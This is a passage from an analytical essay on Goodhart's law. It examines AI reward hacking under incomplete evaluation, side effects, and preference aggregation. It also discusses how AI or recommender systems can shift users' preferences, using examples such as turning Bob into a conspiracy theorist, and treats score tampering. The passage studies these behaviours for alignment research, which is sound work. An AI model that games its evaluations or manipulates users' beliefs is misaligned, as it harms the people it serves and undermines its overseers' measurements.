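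Other remedies change the job or the person doing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. A district could have one tutor for basic skills and another for creative writing. Chaigneau (2026), in *misaligned agents*, proposes hiring managers who care more about the poorly measured part of the job, so that a firm can pay for the rest without leading them to neglect it. Garrabrant's advice for the four types includes none of these remedies, which is a good reason to include omitted qualities in a practical checklist.

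### The same problem in AI

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. Wang and Huang start from four axioms: work has several qualities, an evaluation covers fewer of them than there are, the AI responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. They let wᵢ be the importance of quality i to the designer and rᵢ its weight in the evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation, and not the designer's goals, drives the AI's behaviour. The AI then acts as if the weights were

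λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it does not.

The main proposition is that the AI puts less effort into the qualities the evaluation doesn't cover than would be best for the designer, so the total value is lower. The proof does not depend on how developers trained the AI. In the tutoring example, let λ be 0.5 and let the evaluation cover only comprehension, with its correct weight of 1. The AI acts as if comprehension had a weight of 1 and vocabulary 0.5. It puts 0.8 of its effort into comprehension and 0.2 into vocabulary, and total quality is 1.34.

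Wang and Huang also define a distortion index for each quality, equal to the weight the AI acts on divided by the true weight. They interpret a value above 1 as too much effort and a value below 1 as too little. Here the index is 1 for comprehension and 0.5 for vocabulary. They intend developers to calculate it before releasing a system.

That interpretation is not always correct. Total effort is fixed, so whether a quality gets too much or too little depends on how its index compares with the others. For example, if the evaluation gives comprehension a weight of 0.8, its index is 0.9, which should mean too little effort. But the AI spends 0.76 of its effort on comprehension, when the best share is 0.5. The quality with the lowest index always gets too little effort, and the one with the highest always gets too much. Qualities in between can get too much or too little.

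Under a fifth axiom, each tool an AI system uses, such as a web browser or a database, adds a quality that needs checking. Many pairs of tools add one too, because the AI must also combine them properly. If every pair of 20 tools interacts, there are 20 + 190 = 210 qualities. A developer who adds three checks per tool covers only 60 of them, and the covered share shrinks as the number of tools grows.

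From this, Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but their proposition does not prove that the loss always rises as coverage falls. In their model, if the evaluation covered nothing, only the designer's goals would guide the AI, and there would be no distortion. Suppose, for example, that there are many equally important qualities, with square-root returns, λ = 0.5 and correct weights for the qualities covered. The AI then loses 5.7% of the best possible total when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, but 2.4% when it covers 6%.

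They also argue that a single overall score loses most of the information about an AI's work, no matter how sophisticated the evaluator is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise attributes reward hacking partly to developers compressing many values into a simple reward. This loss of information need not cause harm. For example, an index that weights comprehension and vocabulary equally is a single number, but maximising it leads to exactly the right split of effort.

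### Are side effects extremal failures?

AI researchers often discuss omitted qualities as side effects. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar describe a system whose reward is the same whether or not it breaks a vase. Many outcomes then earn the highest possible reward, and most of them are worse than the best one. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency, because the reward is a simplification that fails once optimisation reaches a situation where the vase matters. One remedy they list is adding a term for omitted preferences, such as a penalty for the system's impact on its surroundings.

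The label fits if vases rarely broke in the situations the designers considered. But if the optimiser is merely indifferent to the vase, chance determines whether it breaks, whereas competition for resources can push an omitted quality down. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where improving one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another. It proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value.

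Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose no value can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 16. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give a total of 20.

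An omitted quality can also lead to a causal failure. Suppose all tutors divide their time equally between tested and untested skills, but some are better teachers. A district that picks tutors whose students score high on tests will get tutors who teach both kinds of skill well. If it instead pays tutors for high scores, they may stop teaching the untested skills. This failure is causal by Garrabrant's sampling test, and it is also adversarial because the tutors respond to an incentive.

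Omission and misweighting are therefore faults in a metric, while the regressional, extremal and causal labels describe how optimisation turns those faults into failures, so a useful diagnosis would include both the fault and the mechanism.

### Combining people's goals

All these examples assume that someone knows, at least in principle, how much each quality matters. The district's weights are wrong because comprehension and vocabulary are equally important to its goal. If parents, teachers and taxpayers disagree about that, it may be unclear which weights are right.

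Suppose they rank three tutoring programmes as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | A | B | C |
| Teachers | B | C | A |
| Taxpayers | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If G represented the majority's preferences, G(A) would have to be greater than G(B), G(B) greater than G(C), and G(C) greater than G(A). No function can satisfy all three conditions.

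Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the difficulty is general. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
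- No single person's preferences always determine the group's.

Some rules give up one of the conditions. For example, five board members could give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. If three of them rank the programmes A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the two members then move C to last place, their ranking becomes B, A, C, and A wins by 8 points to 7. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but the group's ranking of them has reversed, which breaks the second condition.

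Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone and must work for every possible set of rankings, so it does not rule out a group goal altogether. If people's preferences follow certain patterns, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. Another option is to measure how much each outcome matters to each person and add up the results, but this requires a common scale. Suppose programme A is worth 10 units more than B to parents, and B is worth 6 units more than A to teachers. A has the higher total, but doubling the teachers' units would give B the higher total without changing either group's own choices. When a utility function includes the well-being of different people, Neth explicitly assumes that this problem is already solved.

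Whether a case counts as a Goodhart effect depends on whose goal is considered, since Manheim and Garrabrant define the effect by reference to a goal that the optimiser intends. Suppose parents think comprehension matters three times as much as vocabulary, and teachers think both matter equally. An index that weights them 3 to 1 matches the parents' goal exactly and is a faulty proxy only for the teachers' goal. We can judge the index against each group's goal, but there may be no further fact about whether it fails the community. The two groups disagreed about goals before anyone optimised the index, and their disagreement is also different from one person having unclear goals.

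If the community does agree on a rule for combining preferences, the result can serve as G, and ordinary Goodhart effects become possible again. Suppose the board agrees that the points system, applied to members' true rankings, defines its goal. A would then beat B by 8 points to 7. But if the two members whose true ranking is B, A, C report B, C, A instead, B wins by 7 points to 6. The reported rankings were a good proxy for the true ones until these members had a reason to misreport them, so this is adversarial Goodhart.

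## Do the four types need a fixed and well-defined goal?

The board in the last example could agree on a rule because each member had a definite ranking to report, but often even one person has no such ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant assume a fixed goal, G(s), while real wishes can be vague, contradictory or changeable. We can apply the four types to such wishes only after choosing one version of the goal to compare the proxy with, and different choices can lead to different types of failure or to none.

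### Do people have true values?

In a 2021 series of posts called "Reducing Goodhart", the AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner questioned the idea of a single true goal. The series is about value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that work out what people want from what they say and do. Steiner calls the true goal in Garrabrant's taxonomy V, for "True Values". An AI that has learned human values is then a complicated proxy for V. Even if the proxy is very close to V, strong optimisation will probably drive the world into states where the two differ. Steiner calls this picture "Absolute Goodhart". It makes value learning look doomed, because the AI would have to match V exactly.

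Steiner objects that people have no V. A person is a physical system, and anyone who infers values from it has to decide what counts as part of the person, which circumstances to consider, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the results to unfamiliar situations. Someone who says they want to stay alive but drives to work every day might be misjudging the risk or want other things as well as survival. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series, Steiner suggests that even the exact state of someone's brain may be compatible with several acceptable accounts of what they want.

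Steiner therefore proposes "Relative Goodhart", which compares one model of a person's values with other reasonable models instead of with V. Garrabrant's mechanisms become ways that optimising for one model makes it diverge from the others.

The change affects what an AI should do. Suppose an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that maximises the average will serve this meal instead of one that all ten models rate 10. If exactly one model were true, and all ten were equally likely to be it, the standard advice would be to maximise the average. Steiner thinks there is no true model to be uncertain about, and would give more weight to the pessimistic models or penalise meals on which the models disagree.

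Steiner admits that most familiar examples of Goodhart's law don't require any of this. For example, trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought taught them to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The trainers wanted a clean pool and were plainly wrong about what the reward would produce, so it does no harm to say they had true values. Similarly, on any reasonable account of what a school district wants, it prefers pupils who read well to pupils who only type fast.

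These easy cases also help answer a critic's objection that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with that person. If what the AI did is bad according to every reasonable model of the person, we can say that the AI has failed without choosing between the models.

### Does the warning depend on true values?

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that the first post showed only that values are hard to infer, not that no good description of them exists. Shimi also suggested that Goodhart's law, as applied to AI risk, works as an impossibility result. An argument that a task is impossible can make generous assumptions, because the conclusion is stronger if the task fails even under ideal conditions. On this view, Goodhart's law shows that proxies are dangerous even if true values exist. Shimi wrote that if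 they don't exist, the problem gets worse, or at least different.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses a similar strategy. It argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation will make trained AI models deviate from the intended objective however well developers specify it.

Shimi defends the warning in reply, but "impossibility" is too strong for some cases. With normally distributed noise, the expected goal value can keep rising as the regulator selects harder. The absence of true values could also make the task easier in one respect, because Steiner's AI has to satisfy only one of many acceptable accounts of what people want, rather than a single V. It is therefore safer to call the problem different than to call it worse.

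The reply gives less support to the four-way classification. One can assume a true goal for the sake of argument when warning people about proxies, but classifying an actual failure requires knowing how the proxy diverged from the goal, which merely assuming that a true goal exists does not show.

### Two readings of one person

Suppose a digital assistant plans Ruth's evenings and must choose between a television series (A) and a dance class (B). One reading of her values relies on what she chooses when she is free to do anything, and the other on what she says the next morning. The assistant's proxy is based on how much time she usually spends on each activity.

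| Option | Value by her choices | Value by her later judgement | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: television | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B: dance class | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The assistant picks A, and the type of failure depends on which reading we use. On the first reading, A is the right choice but turns out 2 points less valuable than the proxy suggested, which could be an ordinary regressional error. On the second, the assistant has made a mistake that loses Ruth 5 points. If she used to watch for an hour at most and was glad of it the next day, the failure might be extremal, because the assistant assumed that a pattern from short evenings would hold for long ones. If the assistant kept her watching by starting each new episode automatically, the failure would be causal.

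Combining the two readings does not remove the problem. With equal weights, B wins by 6.5 points to 6, but A wins if the first reading gets more than about 56% of the weight. Under a cautious rule that compares the worst scores, B wins by 6 to 2. There may also be no common scale for the two readings, as there was none for parents and teachers. Steiner uses "meta-preferences" for people's views on such questions, including how they want others to interpret them and settle their conflicting wishes. An AI could try to learn Ruth's meta-preferences, but they might conflict too.

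A label can still be accurate if it specifies the reading, as in "the choice was an extremal failure by Ruth's later judgement". In Relative Goodhart, either reading can also serve as the proxy. An assistant that maximises the first reading picks A and loses 5 points on the second, while one that maximises the second picks B and loses 4 points on the first. Neither loss shows that the assistant chose the wrong reading.

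Optimisation could also lead to situations that no reading covers. In one of Steiner's examples, a future AI has to decide whether people should have their minds uploaded to computers in a way that destroys their bodies. Similar people might disagree, or might have felt differently if they had read certain books in a different order. This resembles extremal Goodhart because optimisation has gone beyond the familiar range, and staying closer to that range works as a remedy here too. But in the 2018 paper's extremal models, G still has a value beyond that range and the regulator misjudges it, whereas in Steiner's example G may have no value there.

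### Incoherent goals

One of the authors of the 2018 paper has written separately about unclear goals. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes four main problems that lead to failures of the kind Goodhart and Campbell identified:

- The metric correlates imperfectly with the goal.
- People misuse a correlation and create perverse incentives.
- Good metrics are harder to obtain than convenient ones.
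- People are confused about the goal, or it is incoherent.

Manheim points out that the first three assume a coherent goal that people understand, as did Goodhart and Campbell. This suggests that incoherence is not a fifth type alongside the original four, because each of those describes a way for M to separate from G, while an incoherent goal is a fault in G itself.

The main example is education, which is supposed to give people satisfying lives, prepare them for jobs, encourage their curiosity and make them informed citizens. According to Manheim, these aims are hard to measure and often conflict, and the people who set priorities rarely discuss them. College grades and graduation correlate poorly with the long-term results.

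In this example, G may be undefined if the aims conflict or nobody has worked out what they mean, but a long delay alone does not make it undefined. Whether today's pupils will still read books at 40 is a definite question, even though the district cannot wait for the answer. That goal would be clear even if a reading test were an invalid proxy for it.

The remedies differ as well. For imperfect correlation, Manheim suggests metrics closer to the goal, such as a combination of height, athleticism, skill and experience to predict how well someone plays basketball. Secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric afterwards can reduce manipulation. None of these would help a district that doesn't know what it wants. For incoherent goals, Manheim recommends structured discussion and an acceptable rather than optimal compromise, and warns that using incoherent metrics is often worse than doing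 nothing.

Manheim also connects vague goals with "strategy surrogation", in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treat it as the goal. A district official who began by wanting pupils to read well may end up wanting only high scores, a goal that the test measures perfectly.

### When the optimiser changes the goal

AI systems can change people's goals too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a person's cognitive state, θ, to the standard model of reinforcement learning. θ includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

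In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob gives doing nothing a value of 10 and seeing the theories a value of −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives them a value of 100 and doing nothing a value of −100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. Over ten steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the judging:

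| Whose judgement counts | Always show the theories | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bob at the start | −1,000 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function Bob could come to have. They compare the first row to recommender systems that learn from clicks, and the second to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where people judge answers after reading them.

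The third row favours keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, even though it looks safer. Carroll and colleagues examined eight such criteria. Each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or restricts the AI so much that it can do very little.

Planning over a shorter period, which is one way to optimise less, helps only sometimes. If Bob's judgement at each step counts, turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores lower than doing nothing over two steps (0 compared with 20 in total) but higher over three (100 compared with 30). With clickbait, a longer period can help. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can take into account that users will lose trust.

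Enlarging the state can produce a fixed goal, but it isn't the neutral change of notation that it was for drifting metrics, where the score in each year was a matter of record. If we include θ in the state and define G(s, θ) as the value that Bob gives to s when he is in cognitive state θ, we are choosing the first row of the table, which favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove that including the full history in the state can convert any of these criteria into a fixed reward, but someone has to choose the criterion first.

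The numbers also don't determine the right choice. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired but does want once she has more energy. Many people would accept the influence on Diana and reject the influence on Bob, although the two cases are mathematically identical.

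### Is changing the goal the reverse of tampering?

Tampering raises the score without changing the goal, whereas influence can move the goal closer to the score without changing the score.

Suppose a shopping service ranks products by C, the profit it makes on them. How much a customer values each product, G₀, is independent of C, and both have a variance of 1, so the ranking tells the customer nothing. After years of recommendations, the customer has come to prefer profitable products, and now values each one at

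G₁ = G₀ + C.

The correlation between profit and what the customer wants has risen from 0 to 0.71. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this kind of change "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become part of its users' preferences through long interaction.

This does not fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because optimisation has created a relationship between the ranking and the customer's current goal instead of destroying one. Judged by the customer's original goal, the ranking was an invalid proxy from the start and still is. The equation resembles the one for cobra effects, but in that case the regulator adds its metric to the agent's goal, whereas here the agent, the shopping service, adds its own objective to the customer's goal.

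The answer changes if a consumer watchdog judges the service by its customers' ratings. Suppose the ratings match what customers want at the time, so they used to match G₀ exactly but now have a correlation of only 0.71 with it. If the watchdog's goal is to give customers what they originally wanted, this is a causal failure, and also an adversarial one because the service has its own aims. The service has in effect tampered with the watchdog's measuring instrument, the customers' opinions.

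Whether influence counts as tampering therefore depends on the role of those opinions. If they are evidence of something else, such as people's original wishes or their welfare, causal Goodhart describes what happens when a system changes them. If people's current opinions are the goal, a system that changes them changes the goal, and none of the four types describes that.

Influence can also do harm when the AI pursues exactly the goal it was given. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. An AI that follows this wish encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates being one. The AI has fully achieved his original goal. One could instead treat that goal as a proxy for what he wants now. The failure is then causal, because acting on the goal broke its connection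 with his wishes.

The remedies for tampering do not easily transfer to an AI's influence on people's reward functions. Everitt and colleagues tried to remove an agent's reason for interfering with its reward. But Carroll and colleagues define influence as any change from how people's reward functions would have developed if the AI had done nothing, whether or not the AI benefits. A system rewarded only for behaving randomly has no reason to change anyone's mind, but its behaviour might still do so.

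Protecting the original goal from all change is not a good solution either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied closely to people's past preferences will become less aligned as society changes. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing an AI to influence people only if every version of themselves they could become would rate the AI's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. This would prevent an AI from making Bob a conspiracy theorist, but also from nudging Diana.

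In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the idea that preferences exist independently of people's interactions. Even asking about preferences can affect them. For instance, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran would judge an AI by how it changes people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the AI has manipulated them. This approach does not need a fixed G for what people want. But developers would still have to measure reflective endorsement, perhaps with a survey, and an AI optimised for the survey's results could learn to get people to give the right answers without reflecting.

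## Can any list of Goodhart types be shown to be complete?

Garrabrant left the original list open by counting "(at least) four" mechanisms. Others have claimed more for their own lists. Manheim called a list of multi-agent failures "conceptually complete", and the research organisation Convergence Analysis published what it describes as a complete categorisation of the causes of Goodhart problems. Such a claim could mean three things:

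- Logic: no case could possibly fall outside the list.
- Model: the list covers every error that can occur under stated mathematical assumptions.
- Experience: the list covers every case that anyone has found so far.

A list of Goodhart types is easy to make logically complete, but that completeness is often worthless. A list can also be proved complete within a model, but the proof doesn't cover cases that break the model's assumptions. Experience can make a list more credible, but it cannot rule out a new type.

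### Completeness by logic and within a model

Dividing Goodhart failures into those that begin on a weekday and those that begin at a weekend would give a complete list, as would adding "anything else" to the original four. But neither list would help a school district work out why its reading scores no longer track reading ability.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* contains a more informative list, which is complete within the paper's framework. A trained AI model does worse on its specified objective than the best possible model would, and the paper splits this shortfall into three errors. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model cannot represent the best solution. Estimation error arises because developers have only a sample of the data. Optimisation error arises because training does not find the model that fits this sample best.

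Suppose the finished model gets 14% of new cases wrong. The model that fits the training data best would get 16% wrong, the best model of the chosen type 10%, and the best possible model 5%. The approximation error is then 10 − 5 = 5 points, the estimation error is 16 − 10 = 6, and the optimisation error is 14 − 16 = −2. They add up to 9 points, the full gap between the finished model and the best possible one.

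Optimisation error is negative here, although the paper says that none of these errors can be. This can happen because the model that fits the training data best may not do best on new cases. The total is still correct because the intermediate figures cancel out. This cancelling makes the list complete, however many types it has. Adding a comparison with the best model that the developers' computing budget allowed would give four errors, which would still add up to 9 points.

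The paper then describes two problems outside the sum. A model may change the data it encounters after release (performativity), and the specified objective may be a bad proxy for what the developers wanted. Both problems are central to Goodhart's law, but the list doesn't cover them.

### When do taxonomists stop?

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) proposes a way to build a taxonomy and decide when it is finished. In each round, the researcher examines more cases or reasons from theory, revises the list, and checks it against a set of ending conditions. The paper defines a taxonomy as one or more dimensions, each divided into categories that must not overlap and must together cover every case.

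The original four types meet only some of these conditions:

| Condition | Do the four types meet it? |
|---|---|
| Researchers have examined all cases or a representative sample | No published study appears to have done so |
| Every category contains at least one case | Yes |
| Categories in the same dimension do not overlap | No, since a failure can be both causal and adversarial |
| The last round did not add, split or merge anything | No, since the 2018 paper split three types and Manheim later divided the adversarial type again |

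Labeling the mechanism and the actor separately would remove only part of the overlap between types, because every imperfect proxy has some regressional error. The mechanism label could therefore record only the main cause.

Nickerson and colleagues also want a taxonomy to be comprehensive, which they say can mean either that it classifies all known objects or that it includes all the dimensions that matter. The four types might meet the first standard but not the second. For example, everyone could agree that a failure was causal without recording whether it happened once or in a loop.

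Sorting more cases would help with the first interpretation, but only up to a point. If 60 randomly chosen Goodhart failures all fitted the four types, one could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of all failures fall outside them. But nobody has a list of all failures to sample from, and published examples are probably the clearest ones. New AI systems may also fail in ways that no earlier sample contains.

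The method is meant to produce a useful taxonomy rather than an optimal or final one, and researchers must be able to extend the taxonomy when new kinds of object appear. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, reviewed 164 articles on taxonomies and found that researchers rarely evaluate the ones they build. They also cite a complaint that the ending conditions are often hard to apply.

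### Structure, function and randomness

The Convergence Analysis typology makes the strongest claim to completeness. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, bases it on causal diagrams. Each point in such a diagram stands for a quantity that can vary, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The value of each quantity depends on its causes and on a random component of its own. The basic diagram is

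I → G → M,

where I is what the regulator does, G is the target and M is the measure. For a school district, these could be weekly hours of tutoring, reading ability and test scores.

The district can be wrong about three aspects of this diagram. The first is its structure, meaning which arrows exist. One of Mateusz's examples is the protein plaques found in people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers tried to develop drugs against the plaques, but if the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help.

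The district can also know the right arrows but misjudge a function, meaning how much an effect changes with its cause. It might think every extra hour of tutoring helps equally when pupils tire after five hours. In another of Mateusz's examples, doctors advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, but avoiding them turned out to make allergies more likely.

Finally, the district can misjudge the randomness. If pupils gain one point per hour plus or minus some luck, a district that underestimates the luck will make poor forecasts but still choose the right number of hours. In other cases the error leads the district to choose the wrong number. Suppose pupils gain one point per hour, but drop out and gain nothing if the hours exceed a personal limit. A district that thinks everyone's limit is 5 will choose 5 hours. If half the pupils actually have a limit of 3, the average gain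 is 2.5 points, while 3 hours would have given an average of 3 points.

Mateusz also distinguishes three reasons for such errors. In a learning failure, the diagram was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right when the agent learned it but became outdated. In a "non-interference failure", it would have stayed right if the agent's own action had not upset it. Combining the aspects with the reasons gives nine cells, which the tutoring example can fill:

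| Wrong aspect | Learning | Transfer | Non-interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Keen families book more hours and read more at home, but the tutoring itself does nothing | A new website starts to leak the test passages | Parents stop reading with children who get tutoring |
| Function | The district fits a straight line to a curve | The publisher makes the questions easier | The district expands tutoring so fast that companies hire weaker tutors |
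| Randomness | The district assumes that everyone's limit is 5 hours | New pupils arrive whose limits vary more | Longer sessions make attendance more erratic |

The argument for completeness rests on the fact that the arrows, functions and random components determine the expected result of every possible action. If the district is right about all three when it acts, and calculates correctly, it will choose the best action available. A worse choice must therefore involve an error in at least one of the three or in the calculation.

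This completeness holds only within a model, and the condition about calculation already causes a problem. Mateusz acknowledges that a lack of time or computing power can also cause Goodhart problems, but says this blurs into a lack of knowledge. In practice, a miscalculated ranking of actions is an error of function under the typology, even if the district knows every function exactly.

The model also requires a utility function so that the district can compare gambles. Mateusz says that if randomness is negligible, it is enough for every set of available actions to contain a best one. Even that weaker condition fails for someone like Ruth, whose choices and later judgements favour different evenings.

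### How the typology sorts the original four

An appendix to the post gives the original types these places:

| Original type | Place in the typology |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The action affects the measure directly as well as through the target |
| Causal | The agent misunderstands the structure, for example because the action does not affect the target |
| Extremal | A special case of an error in function |
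| Adversarial | A special case of the environment changing after the agent learned about it |

Two of the four types, regressional and causal, concern structure. Adversarial Goodhart is now classed as a reason for error rather than an aspect of the diagram. This agrees with the earlier finding that it answers a different question from the other three.

None of the four types corresponds to randomness, so adding it gives more detail. A district that expects normally distributed noise but gets heavy-tailed noise has made an error of randomness, and the error can change which programme it should choose. The verbal definition of regressional Goodhart covers both kinds of noise without distinguishing them.

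The treatment of regressional Goodhart is less convincing. Mateusz argues that Garrabrant's "noise" must be a direct arrow from the action to the measure, because the random components in a causal diagram do not respond to anything else. This makes sense if the action is the choice of a programme, which determines both its pupils' ability and the luck in their scores, and so affects M by two routes. But a district that alters its own records also affects M directly. The diagram therefore has the same arrows for choosing a programme because its pupils were lucky and for tampering with records, although a second test with independent errors would help only with the first.

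### Does every Goodhart problem come from a misunderstanding?

According to Mateusz, all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding how the intervention, target and measure are causally related, but Manheim and Garrabrant think that causal Goodhart can occur without any misunderstanding.

Manheim and Garrabrant disagree with Mateusz less than they seem to. If a planner forgets that windmills slow the wind, Manheim and Garrabrant would blame a lack of foresight, while Mateusz would call it a misunderstanding, because the planner's diagram had no arrow from windmills to wind speed.

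The remaining disagreement comes from their definitions. For Mateusz, a Goodhart failure occurs when the target changes less favourably than the agent expected, and the agent then sees that it should have acted differently. For Manheim and Garrabrant, it is enough that the correlation collapses, as it did when the district made every pupil read for the same long stretch at home. If the district had predicted the collapse, and cared more about better readers than about informative scores, it would have misunderstood nothing and had nothing to regret, so the collapse would be a Goodhart effect but not a Goodhart failure in Mateusz's sense.

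The same applies to regressional cases with normal noise, where the highest-scoring programme may disappoint the district but is still the best choice.

Regret can also occur without any misunderstanding. A district that knows half of all pupils have a limit of 3 hours is right to choose 3. If this year's pupils have a limit of 5, it will wish it had chosen 5, although its diagram was correct. The definition must therefore mean that the agent should have acted differently based on what it could have learned from a correct diagram, not on how things turned out.

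The typology also includes errors that are not Goodhart failures. One of Mateusz's examples of an error in function is the belief, before Kepler, that planets move in circles. That was a mistake about how position depends on time, but it involved no optimisation. The typology is better described as a complete list of the ways to be wrong about a causal diagram. It covers Goodhart effects only where they come from such errors.

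### Where do tampering and drift belong?

Suppose a tutoring company secretly adds five points to its pupils' scores. The company has not misunderstood anything, so the typology can describe only the district's mistake. The district did not know that the company could affect scores directly, which is an error of structure.

The type of failure depends on when and why the company started altering scores. If it was already doing so when the district collected its data, this is a learning failure. If it started later for reasons unrelated to the district, this is a transfer failure. If it started because the district introduced a bonus for high scores, the district's action changed the diagram, so this is a non-interference failure. Mateusz classes all adversarial Goodhart as a change in the environment, but many cobra effects are better classed as non-interference failures.

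Even the aspect can vary. If companies were always supposed to enter their own scores, the arrow was already in the diagram and only the function has changed. If someone adds points to a random half of the programmes, the district may think the test has become noisier. Tampering can therefore appear in any of the nine cells, but the remedy in every cell is to secure the records.

Drift is easier to place. A metric that used to be reliable and has become outdated is a transfer failure by definition. For example, when the puzzles in an intelligence test become more familiar, the function linking ability to scores changes. If general practices change how they book appointments because the government has set a target, that is a non-interference failure. The distinction between these two failures nearly matches the scope condition, which concerns whether optimisation caused the failure. The original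 four types have no such built-in check, which counts in the typology's favour.

However, the boundaries between the reasons are not firm. Mateusz concedes that, strictly speaking, an agent cannot change a causal diagram by acting on the quantities in it. It can only seem to do so if the diagram was incomplete, and therefore wrong from the start. Adding the date to the diagram likewise turns transfer failures into errors in the original diagram, since a complete diagram would have included the change. With a large enough diagram, every error becomes a learning failure and the nine cells reduce to three. As with enlarging the state, the larger description is always available but can hide a useful distinction.

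### Sorting failures by outcome

Another way to guarantee coverage is to ignore causes and ask what happens as optimisation continues. If the district raises its threshold by one point, the expected ability of the programmes it keeps must rise, stay the same or fall.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results about the discrepancy between measure and goal lead to a list of this kind. They keep only the top fraction α of options by M, calculate the correlation between M and G within that group, and examine how it changes as α approaches zero. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation becomes useless, with a correlation near zero, and strong if it becomes harmful, with a negative correlation. The third possibility is Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign Goodhart, in which further optimisation still helps.

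Which of these occurs depends on the tails of the two distributions. Extreme values become rare much more slowly in a power-law distribution than in a normal one.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Result of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation slowly falls to zero, but the expected goal value rises |
| Bounded | Exponential | The expected goal value rises, then stays flat |
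| Bounded | Power law | The expected goal value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a much thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

In the fourth case, optimisation makes the measure better, because the highest scores nearly always come from excellent options.

How far a regulator can select on a proxy before it fails depends heavily on how the discrepancy is distributed. For a proxy that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and a normal discrepancy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb implies that the correlation stays clearly positive until the regulator keeps fewer than about one option in 50 billion. If the discrepancy follows a power law instead, trouble may start when the regulator keeps fewer than 14% of options.

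A calculation explains why the correlation can become negative. If a power-law discrepancy has exceeded some large value, it has probably exceeded it by a lot. For a power law with an exponent of 3.5, an option with goal value g that passes a high threshold m has an expected score of

m + (m − g) / 1.5.

With a threshold of 10, the average score among options that pass is 16.7 for those with a goal value of 0 and 16 for those with a goal value of 1. The worse options need a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot the threshold. So among options that pass, the worse ones have higher scores on average.

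These labels don't separate cases as clearly as the three possible results of a single step. That list of results is logically complete for each step, but not for the whole process. In the third row of the table, the correlation becomes negative and then returns to zero, so someone who looked only at the limit might call the case weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a bounded goal with a log-normal discrepancy, another heavy-tailed distribution. The expected goal value rose, fell and rose again, although they have not proved this.

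*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches a similar result about tails when the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise. A reviewer objected that independence is implausible, because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains.

### What an outcome leaves out

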